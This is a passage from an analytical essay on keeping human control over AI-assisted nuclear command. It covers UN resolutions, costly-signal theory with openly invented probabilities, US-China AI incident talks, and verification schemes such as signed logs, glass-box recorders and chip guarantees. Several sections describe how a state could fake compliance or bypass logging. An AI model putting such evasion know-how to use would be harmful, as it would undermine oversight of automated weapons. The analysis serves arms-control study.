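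It may also matter who made the demand. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, but other states can use them to judge a nuclear power's conduct. A government decides for itself what counts as critical under its own voluntary pledge, but if it accepts the Assembly's wording, it invites questions about systems it keeps secret.

The three governments may have had different reasons. The United States also voted against a resolution on military AI in general, which passed 167 to 5, and against one on autonomous weapons, which passed 164 to 6. Britain and France opposed neither, so they seem to object to outside demands on nuclear command rather than to discussing military AI at the UN. The American objection looks broader, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

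It is unclear whether a second nuclear resolution followed in 2026. That autumn, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a text calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with the support of 163 states. That text concerned a separate negotiation in Geneva.

### Geneva and the nuclear ban treaty

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant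 achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

The mandate is unlikely to cover most of the systems that inform a nuclear decision, since a program that assesses a missile warning is not itself a weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy has the same gap. The talks could still help nuclear command by producing an agreed account of what a person must know and be able to do before a machine uses force. The Red Cross wants the instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, and a test for unpredictability would also be relevant to warning software. The convention's members work by consensus, so Russia's objections to the vocabulary will make an agreed account hard to write.

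On 4 December 2026, at the end of the first conference to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the treaty's 75 parties called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. They warned that AI could raise the risks in early warning, the first step of the process, as well as in command and communications. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The parties can keep the subject on the agenda of other meetings, but they have no say in how the nuclear-armed states' command systems work.

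### What an unverified pledge changes

A pledge probably has the most effect inside the government that makes it. An engineer who proposes removing crews from the firing sequence of American missiles has to explain how the design fits Section 1638, and an officer who dislikes the design can cite the law against it. The section may not stop a determined president, since its sentence on what AI "should not" do includes no test or penalty, and "should not" is weaker than a ban. But it makes careless delegation harder, and careless delegation may be more common than a deliberate decision to automate a launch.

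The American pledge has also lasted from the Biden administration, which made it in 2022, to the Trump administration, which renewed it in 2026 despite their disagreements over AI. By contrast, a dialogue on AI that American and Chinese officials began in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the change of president, according to Asia Society. A one-sentence policy is easier to maintain than a dialogue because it needs no staff and a new administration can renew it with almost no effort.

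That low cost is why a rival learns so little from it. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a state has secretly automated its launch decision at 20 per cent. A state with people in charge would issue a pledge 95 per cent of the time, and a state that had automated would issue the same pledge 90 per cent of the time, to avoid suspicion. These figures are invented. After hearing the pledge, the rival should put the chance of secret automation at

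(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19%.

The pledge has lowered the estimate by about one percentage point. A refusal would have raised it to 33 per cent, because in this example the automated state is twice as likely to refuse. A government may therefore gain by making a promise even if it reassures hardly anyone. The votes in December 2025 may likewise have raised rivals' estimates, if rivals took them for a refusal instead of an objection to the text.

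Concern for its reputation could discourage a state from breaking its pledge. If it were caught automating its launch decision after promising not to, other governments would trust its other assurances less, and its allies might object. But someone has to discover the violation, and even Perimeter escaped the notice of some senior American officials. Software is easier to hide than Perimeter's rockets, and a state could change it overnight. Fear of exposure is more likely to restrain a government whose press and legislature can investigate it, so its pledge may deserve more belief than the same pledge from a government without that scrutiny.

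Once two governments have both used the phrase "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a diplomat can ask whether a veto counts as control without first arguing that control matters. But shared language can also hide a disagreement. In the autumn of 2026, American officials spoke of humans in military operations and Chinese officials spoke of AI under human control, and each side could believe that the other had accepted its meaning.

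Governments could reduce that risk without disclosing anything about their command systems. Each could say whether its pledge allows radar data to be filtered without human review, missiles to be fired without crews, or a launch to go ahead unless a leader objects. The answers would still be unverified, but a government would find it harder to explain away a false answer to a specific question than a broken promise of "human control".

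## How a state could signal human control without inspections

A state that has secretly automated its decisions can still easily pledge human control, so a rival learns more from an action that such a state would lose too much by imitating. Political scientists call this kind of action a costly signal, and the standard account is James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997).

Fearon, writing mainly about threats, distinguishes two ways to make them credible. Leaders can sink costs by taking an immediate loss whatever happens next, as when they mobilise troops. They can also tie their own hands, so that they suffer a loss only if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

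Tying hands and sinking costs both work differently when a state wants to reassure a rival. To tie its hands, the state arranges to face a penalty if it gives the launch decision to a machine. A state that never wants to do so loses very little, and it can keep its promise without fighting anyone. Sinking costs works less well for reassurance. Mobilisation is informative because a state will spend more on a dispute if it cares a great deal about the outcome. But a state with a secret launch machine may want its rival's trust as much as an honest state does, or more if it plans to exploit that trust. If a government spent $10 billion on an unrelated show of goodwill, its rival would learn only that the government badly wanted to be believed.

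### When a signal is informative

Let *B* be what a state gains if its rival believes that people control its weapons. Let *H* be the cost of a signal to an honest state, which does keep people in control, and *D* the cost to a dishonest one, which has secretly automated. Only the honest state sends the signal if

*H* < *B* < *D*.

The invented figures below set *B* at 10 for both states.

| Signal | *H* | *D* | Who sends it |
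|---|---|---|---|
| A bare statement | 0 | 1 | Both |
| An expensive gesture unrelated to launch systems | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Visibly removing equipment that an automatic launch would need | 4 | 30 | Only the honest state |
| Taking every missile off alert when the missiles are vulnerable | 15 | 30 | Neither |

The bare statement fails because the dishonest state loses only 1 by making it and gains 10 if believed. That small loss may explain why governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, a pattern observed by Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The signal in the last row would be very hard to fake, but an honest state with vulnerable missiles would also lose too much by sending it. If the dishonest state gains more from being believed, because it hopes to catch its rival off guard,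 *D* must exceed that larger benefit.

Real signals are less tidy. Take again the rival that puts the chance of secret automation at 20 per cent. Suppose an honest state would remove the equipment 60 per cent of the time, and an automated state would find a way to fake the removal 5 per cent of the time. After seeing the removal, the rival should put the chance at

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 2%.

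The pledge in the earlier example lowered the estimate only to 19 per cent. But if the state keeps the equipment, the estimate rises to 37 per cent, so an honest state that needs the equipment for another purpose would look more suspicious than before.

A state that ties its hands with a promise is punished for breaking it only if someone finds out. The expected penalty is therefore the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If a false promise brings a benefit of 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of discovery has to exceed 25 per cent to deter a dishonest state. At 5 per cent, the expected penalty is only 2, and the dishonest state makes the promise anyway. A government that wants to tie its hands over secret software therefore needs both a large penalty and a good chance of discovery.

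Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They add two kinds of cost to Fearon's. A state bears installment costs over time, for instance by maintaining a system to monitor how it uses AI chips. It bears reducible costs at the start but can offset them later, and one of their examples is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret. Investment in warning software that officers understand would also be a reducible cost, since the software improves the state's own decisions.

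Their categories describe when a state incurs the cost of a signal, but not whether that cost would be higher for a dishonest state. Interpretable warning software would help an honest state's officers, but a dishonest state could buy the same software and connect it to an automated launch program. To distinguish the two, a signal must require giving up something that only a state with automated launch wants.

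### What a state could do alone

Six steps come up often, and each has drawbacks. The entries below are rough judgments, because much depends on a state's geography and forces.

| Step | What a rival would see | How fast the state could reverse it | Cost in deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding domestic law | The text, the debate and any public enforcement | Months by open repeal, hours by secret defiance | Small |
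| Two-person procedures | Published rules and perhaps the size of crews | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes of delay, and a risk of refusal |
| A physical break between advice and launch systems | Almost nothing from outside | Hours for a cable, months for redesigned hardware | Slightly slower launch |
| Lower alert levels | Warhead storage sites, convoys and bombers on the ground | Hours to weeks | Large if the weapons are vulnerable |
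| Giving up launch on warning | A declaration, and perhaps exercises that match it | Minutes, while the missiles stay ready | The possible loss of missiles in silos |
| Survivable forces that can wait | Submarines leaving port, mobile launchers and budgets | Years | None, though the money is large |

A law constrains a government most when someone can expose a breach. Section 1638, the American policy on positive human action, carries no penalty. A stronger version could make it a crime to connect a launch system to software that can fire it, require a named official to certify compliance every year, and protect staff who report a violation. The first two changes would raise the penalty, and the third would make discovery more likely. Beijing would still have to believe that Congress could find out about a secret programme. Washington would learn even less from a similar Chinese law, because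 China has no independent legislature or press to expose a breach.

Two-person procedures are a poor signal of human control by themselves. The two officers who turn the keys check that an order is genuine, but they may know nothing about the warning that prompted it. A rival also cannot tell from a distance whether crews or a computer would send the final command. However, many people have to know the procedures, which makes it riskier to abandon them secretly. A government that replaced its launch crews with software would have to keep thousands of current and former officers quiet.

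The physical break fits the theory best. In the simplest version, the warning software shows its assessment on a screen, the launch console accepts only commands entered by hand, and no cable or radio link joins them. This would delay a force that relies on people by perhaps a minute, while a force that relies on a machine could no longer use it to launch, so *D* is far above *H*. But a rival can't confirm by satellite that the link is absent. A government could publish the design, but a rival would need hardware checks to know that the consoles in service matched it.

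Lower alert levels are easier to see, and they work regardless of the software. If a state stores its warheads miles from its missiles, no program can launch the warheads until people have driven them to the missiles and fitted them. States can lower alert levels without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and missiles already due for retirement off round-the-clock alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later.

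Putting weapons back on alert is dangerous because the state's convoys would look like preparations for an attack, and a rival might strike before they arrived. In the earlier first-strike condition, missiles without warheads lower *L*₁, the rival's loss if it strikes first. If *L*₁ falls from 600 to 300 while *L*₂ stays at 1,000, striking looks better than waiting once the rival thinks an attack is more than 30 per cent likely, rather than 60. A state can largely avoid this danger by taking only its vulnerable missiles off alert and keeping enough submarines at sea.

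Abandoning launch on warning would give leaders the most time to check an alarm, but it is the easiest of the six steps to reverse. As long as the missiles are fuelled and the warning satellites work, a president could change the policy after an alarm and then order a launch, and no rival could know beforehand. Retiring the silo missiles would make the promise much more believable, but it would be a real sacrifice for countries that keep much of their force in silos.

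Survivable forces, such as missile submarines, strengthen both the threat and the assurance. Submarines take many years and a great deal of money to build, so they are the clearest sunk cost on the list. But they are only an indirect signal, because a state with less need for a launch machine may still have one. The Soviet Union built Perimeter even though it had missile submarines on patrol. Submarines close to a rival's coast can also look like first-strike weapons, because their missiles would arrive within minutes.

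The steps that rivals can see most easily therefore reveal the least about software, and a state might do better to combine several steps. For example, it could keep submarines at sea, remove the warheads from its silo missiles, and pass a law with penalties for automating launch. The submarines would preserve its ability to retaliate while the silo missiles were disarmed. Removing the warheads would prevent a program from launching a strike with the state's fastest missiles, and the law would discourage officials from automating launch from the submarines. Rivals would still have to rely on the law, and on crews who might disclose a violation, for assurance that the submarines remained under human control.

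Rivals also have to notice a signal and read it correctly. In RAND's wargame, an opponent could easily have missed the players' signals. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommend practising with signals in tabletop exercises, where officials talk through an imaginary crisis, and in dialogues with allies and competitors.

### What rivals could do together

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary, reciprocal step, such as notification or a hotline, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts these measures with arms control, which usually includes verification and enforcement. It argues that arms control for AI is unlikely soon, partly because cheating would be hard to detect and governments do not want to disclose what their systems can do.

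Most of these measures are easy for any state to take, so they do little to expose one that lies about its launch systems. They help more when both governments are honest and one is about to misread the other. Suppose Country A's mobile launchers leave their bases, and Country B's estimate of an attack rises to 65 per cent, just above the 60 per cent at which it would strike first. A tells B that this is an exercise. If a state holding an exercise would send that message 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker would send it 60 per cent of the time, B's estimate falls to about 55 per cent and B waits. If an attacker would always send it, the message instead raises B's estimate to 67 per cent, further above the threshold for a strike.

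Advance notice is harder to abuse, because an attacker that announces the date and place of an exercise weeks ahead invites its rival to watch. For AI, governments could announce exercises in which ships run their defences automatically, and report false alarms that have caused forces to move. They could also give notice of major changes to warning software, without describing the code, so that rivals who notice odd behaviour in the following weeks can consider an innocent explanation.

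Governments could also exchange information on doctrine and testing. Each could say which steps always need a person, what tests a system must pass before officers rely on it, who can reject it, and how often it is retested. Perry World House sees an opportunity here because much military AI has commercial origins. The standards and testing practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than those of a secret weapons programme. However, a model that passes a public test may behave differently with military data and instructions.

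A joint exercise would test the arrangements. American and Chinese officials could rehearse a scenario in which one side's software falsely reports an attack. They might discover that nobody knows whom to call, or that the two sides translate "incident" differently. They would learn little about each other's war plans, because every player would tailor their behavior to what they wanted the other side to see.

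### The record of the Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teletype line the next year. War on the Rocks reports that Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation.

A 1967 message shows how such a line can help. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet officers could have mistaken this for the start of American intervention. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The Soviets could not verify this at once, but they could watch where the aircraft went and would soon have discovered a lie.

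The line also carried threats. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn of possible military action if Israel did not stop fighting. In the 1973 war, after Moscow suggested that it might send troops, the United States put its forces worldwide on a higher alert even though it had the hotline. The record shows at most that leaders could explain themselves faster, and nobody can prove that the line prevented a war.

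Hotline diplomacy outlasted the Soviet Union. War on the Rocks traces the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers back to the hotline. The two governments agreed to the centers in 1987, and their work expanded to cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. Other measures proved easier to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks argues that even then, departures from expected behaviour can give a rival early warning.

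China has been less dependable in this kind of communication, which matters because a message about a false alarm would need an answer within minutes. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined.

### The US–China incident channel

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 came out of trade talks. According to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue at the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. War on the Rocks reports that the United States proposed it as a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents, and quotes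 Bessent on moving "from opaque to more transparency".

The two governments have published very little about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that he expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first need to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack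 that shuts down a hospital.

These examples mostly concern civilian systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. She also distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In September 2026 she and Tianjiao Jiang proposed safeguards between the two countries. Jiang's call for a common definition of human control matters for the channel because, if the two governments disagree about when people are in control, they will also disagree about when losing control is an incident worth reporting.

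A hypothetical case shows how quickly a nuclear notification might have to be sent. Chinese warning software mistakes a satellite launch for a missile, and some mobile launchers leave their garrisons. Officers find the error six minutes later, but American satellites have already detected the movement. Beijing wants to tell Washington that the alarm was false and the launchers are going back. If the duty officer can send a prepared message, it might arrive within minutes. If the message needs clearance from the military, the foreign ministry and the Vice Premier's office, American commanders may have responded before it arrives. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks makes fast notification harder to arrange, because finance and commerce officials do not run warning centres.

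The Chinese side seems to have considered some of these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists three possible directions for the November talks. The first is a shared way of classifying risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second is rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a side fails to report. The third is to place AI governance in a wider framework and hear from more countries. If failing to report had consequences, the channel would no longer be purely voluntary, but it is hard to see who would impose them on either government.

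Describing American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

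The dialogue itself seems to have been set for a later date. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's commentary for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), was still discussing what the talks should take up next, and argued for the duties of developers before they release a system. Since then there has been no clear public sign of whether the exchange took place, and no published result. Washington and Beijing therefore cannot be credited with an agreed threshold, a staffed channel or a shared definition.

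Nuclear questions may fit better in the talks on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen. If those talks happen, they would more naturally involve the officials who know how warning and launch systems work.

### Whether talks help spies or buy time

Some people in both capitals will suspect that the other side wants these talks for its own ends. An incident report can reveal which system failed and how. A rival that learns which heat patterns fool a warning system could reproduce them, or at least know when the other side is confused. Exchanges on testing carry the same risk, because the errors testers look for suggest which errors they have found. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

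A state can reduce this risk by disclosing the consequences of a failure without its cause. In the hypothetical case, Beijing needs to say only that the alarm was false, that certain launchers moved because of it, and by what hour they will return. Washington can check their return by satellite without knowing what caused the software's error. Exchanges about testing can likewise cover who may reject a system and how often staff retest it, without listing its failures. Some risk remains, because even admitting to a false alarm reveals something. A state would probably admit to one only if American satellites had already detected its forces moving, in which case it would have less to hide.

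Critics who object to delay say a rival could keep talking while it automates, and governments would put off tougher measures to avoid disrupting the talks. There is some reason to worry. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needed to stop the spiral of American export controls and should "negotiate night and day". War on the Rocks describes a subtler danger, that negotiating becomes an end in itself and crowds out narrower measures that would do more good.

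So far the talks have done little to restrain either country. War on the Rocks points out that the dialogue and the channel don't limit either country's AI development or change the balance of power. The US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times. A rival gains little time from talks that do not slow its opponent. The argument that talks buy a rival time would be stronger if Washington or Beijing began to postpone work on survivable forces or better warning systems because the dialogue seemed to be going well. Either government can avoid this by continuing that work alongside the talks.

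Perry World House argues that an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years, even if AI changes quickly, because militaries are slow to absorb the technology. This argument holds better for crews, doctrine and buildings than for software, which a state can replace quickly. A rule requiring notification whenever forces move because of a false alarm would still apply after the software changed, because it does not depend on which program raised the alarm.

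## How human control could be inspected and verified

When a state announces its exercises or passes a law against automated launch, its rival still has only the state's word for what its software does. Verification would give the rival independent evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, countries may have no means of getting such evidence about human control of nuclear weapons.

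A launch console that waits for an officer and one that launches by itself can have identical hardware and differ only in their software. An engineer could swap the software within minutes of the inspectors' departure. The inspectors would probably never see either version, because letting a rival read a command system's code would reveal where to attack it. In wargames run by Schneider and colleagues, a vulnerability of that kind tempted teams to strike.

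Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggests looking for evidence that a person gave a particular order. A state might be able to provide this even if inspectors cannot show that a machine is unable to act alone.

### A signed order and a sealed log

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, offers tools for this. Suppose an officer orders mobile missile launchers out of their garrison, and the rival later asks whether a person or a program gave the order. A scheme for answering could work like this:

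1. The officer signs the order. She carries a token containing a private key, which is a long secret number. The token combines the key with the text of the order to produce a digital signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
2. The device that releases the launchers ignores any command without a valid signature.
3. A log records the order, the signature and the time. Each entry also contains a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a record. If anyone changes a single character of the record, the code no longer matches. The log is therefore tamper-evident, which means that people can still alter it but cannot hide that they did.
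4. Every hour, the state sends its rival a hash that covers the whole log. This is a commitment. It reveals nothing about the entries, but it fixes them, because the rival would notice if the state later produced a different version.
5. After an incident, the state opens the relevant entry. The rival recalculates the hash and compares it with the one it already holds.

If the entries are short and predictable, the rival could guess their contents by hashing every likely order until one matched, so each entry needs a long random number added to it before it is hashed. The state should also send its commitment every hour whether or not anything has happened, since a burst of messages would reveal an alert. It also needs to be able to open one entry without exposing the others, which it can do by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single hash covers them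 all. With a million entries, about 20 intermediate hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry was among them.

The commitment shows only that the entry existed by the time the rival received it. An officer could have signed a stack of blank approvals the week before. To rule that out, the rival can send a new random number every hour for the officer's token to include in each signature. If a signature contains the number sent at two o'clock and the commitment to its log arrived at three, it must have been made between two and three. If the line fails, the token can keep using the last number, but the rival will know the time of signing less precisely.

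### What a valid signature leaves open

A successful check shows that a particular key was used to sign a particular order within that hour, and that nobody has changed the record since. It does not show who used the key, or whether a person did. An officer could leave her token in the console and let software request signatures all day. A fingerprint reader on the token would make this harder, though the state being checked would be the one installing it.

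The check cannot show that the officer understood what she was signing either. Of the conditions for real human judgment, a log captures time best, because it can record how long an assessment was on the screen before the officer signed. It could also give some evidence that officers have the authority to refuse. If a state opened a random selection of entries from its drills and some showed officers rejecting the software's advice, the rival would have evidence that a pledge could not provide, though the state could have staged those refusals. A log in which officers approved all 500 recommendations would be less reassuring, but the software might have been right every time.

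The largest gap is that the log covers only the device that keeps it. A state could keep perfect records for its official consoles and still build a second transmitter that needs no signature. Recorders on the launchers would help, because they would record any movement that had no matching signature, but the state could tamper with those too.

For nuclear weapons, the scheme also has a timing problem, because nobody is going to hold an inquiry into the log after a nuclear exchange. It is useful for events short of that, such as false alarms, alerts, missile tests and launchers leaving their garrisons.

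### The proposal of 2013

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) sketched a scheme of this kind for armed drones and other remotely operated weapons. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want to limit such weapons. Their treaty would ban machines from selecting and attacking targets by themselves, except for some defences against incoming missiles and shells. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that software has no autonomous option, so their scheme would record each attack instead.

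The operator and the commander would each hold a physical key that the weapon needs to work. When the operator ordered an attack, the console would save what was on the screen, the commands, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state would keep this record, while a sealed recorder on the console would store only a hash of the record and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because everyone would know its design. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to collect the hashes and check that the boxes still worked.

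A second glass box, on the weapon, would note when the weapon fired and receive the hash from the console over the radio link. An order logged at the console at 14:03:10 could have caused a drone to fire at 14:03:12, but not at 14:03:08. When evidence pointed to an illegal attack, the treaty organisation could ask the state for the record and compare it with the hash. Gubrud later raised the possibility of a quota of random checks, so that a state could not count on its routine attacks going unexamined.

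This deals with the second path better than a console log alone, because a drone that fires without an order creates its own record. Investigators can also use the video to judge whether the operator had enough information. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they can't.

The radio link is the weak point of this system. The console sends its hash immediately after the attack, so if an enemy jams the link at that moment, the hash will be missing even if a human properly ordered the attack, just as it would be if the drone had attacked without an order. Jamming is common in war, and a state that had broken the rules could blame it for every missing hash.

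Gubrud and Altmann call their scheme a conceptual sketch and concede that it is hard to prove a command came from a particular person. They consider their whole package, including inspections and forensic investigation, sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic targets. They say stronger measures may be necessary for strategic weapons, but they do not design any.

### Guarantees built into chips

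A more ambitious idea is to monitor the computing itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can sign statements about what the AI chip has done. For example, it might certify that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Breaking into the enclosure erases the processor's private key, so an intruder cannot use it to sign false statements.

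The design has to satisfy countries that distrust each other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could also design the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. A government might accept this arrangement in a data centre. It would be much more reluctant to put a rival's processor inside its nuclear command system, where a hidden flaw could block or reveal an order.

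How strong the enclosure must be depends on what a state wants to prove. For claims about the past, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider visible evidence of tampering sufficient. A promise about the future needs stronger protection, because a state could openly break the seal on the first day of a war and then use the chip as it liked. For such promises, Petrie and Aarne would have the enclosure permanently disable the chip before an intruder could bypass the rules.

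In a nuclear force, that would create a conflict between "never" (weapons must never be used without authorization) and "always" (they must always work when ordered). A launcher that destroys its own electronics when it detects tampering might also do so after a hard knock or a faulty reading, and a rival would have a strong incentive to learn how to trigger it. Nuclear states are therefore more likely to accept seals that only show tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recommends this standard for AI chips generally and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors aim to detect cheating but cannot physically prevent it.

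None of this is ready. Ansari sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use:

| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting buildings in person | Deployable now |
| Locating chips by how quickly they answer a signal | Near-term, in its software form |
| Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures | Needs research and development; no working prototype |
| Computing that starts only when several parties have signed | Speculative |

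Existing products also give reason for caution. Researchers repeatedly broke into Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors that was meant to keep its contents safe even from the computer's owner. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, probably by adding parts to existing machines. They estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from the most advanced AI work. If a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, this would happen between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

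Military uses are further off. Aarne and Petrie consider whether a state could prove that its drones require a human in the loop, and call the idea "still quite speculative". Someone would have to translate the rule into a test that a chip can perform, and make sure that the army could not swap the chip for an unrestricted one in wartime. A state could also stop giving evidence at any time. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still work if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind, but if a state suddenly stopped during a crisis, its rival might think it was preparing to attack.

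Even a perfect guarantee processor would not detect the simplest automated launch systems. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, but a program that fires missiles when a sensor reading passes a threshold can run on almost any processor. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter launch system with early-1980s electronics.

### Methods from nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have long had to examine things that states want to hide. One solution is managed access, in which the host lets inspectors in but controls what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same approach. It allows a host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile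 while covers hid their shape.

Inspectors could visit a launch centre on similar terms. With the computers logged off and the cabinets covered, they might still follow the cables from the launch console and check that none came from the room where the warning software runs. They could also count the seats and locks and watch a crew perform a drill. Logging off the computers would protect the host's secrets, but it would also prevent inspectors from examining the software that determines whether a launch requires the crew. Even if they found no cable, there could be a radio link hidden behind a panel.

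Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a ban on the Soviet SS-20 missile when the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, which experts on both sides could check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because methods for reading what a neural network has learned cannot yet settle an argument between specialists, let alone between governments.

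The problem is harder with warheads because the radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment with an information barrier, which hides the sensitive measurement and shows inspectors only a pass or fail light. The host fears that the equipment will leak the measurement, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the light.

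In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret measurement. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 counts to a detector, and the host wants to hide that number. The host secretly loads the detector with 700 counts beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000, and the inspector reads only the total. A fake that adds only 250 counts gives 950. The host could try to disguise the fake by loading 750 counts for it, so the inspector tosses a coin to decide which of two loaded detectors to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on a warhead already accepted as genuine. A cheating host is caught half the time in one round and 97 per cent of the time over five.

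Comparison with a trusted reference could work for software as well. A state could give inspectors a hash of its approved console program, and they could check that the program on every console has the same hash without reading the code. A console could be rigged to report the hash of a program it was not running, so the inspectors would have to read the memory chips with equipment that both sides trusted. Matching hashes would show only that all the consoles held the same program, so someone both governments trusted would still have to read the reference copy and confirm that it waits for a person's decision.

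### Inspecting a sample

No host would let inspectors take apart every console, but a random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose a state declares 100 consoles and has secretly altered 5 of them. The inspectors choose 20 at random. They miss all 5 only if every altered console is among the 80 they leave alone, and the chance of that is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 32%.

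So they have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one, if they can recognise an alteration when they see it. The last column below shows how much the chance depends on that condition.

| Altered consoles among 100 | Consoles inspected | Chance of recognising an altered one | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 68% |
| 5 | 45 | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 41% |
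| 5 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 20% |

Finding no altered consoles still lowers a rival's suspicion. The rival in the earlier example puts the chance of secret automation at 20 per cent. If a state that had automated would have altered 5 consoles, and the inspectors recognise every alteration, finding nothing in 20 consoles lowers the estimate to about 7 per cent. If they recognise only half, it falls to 13 per cent, compared with 19 per cent after a bare pledge.

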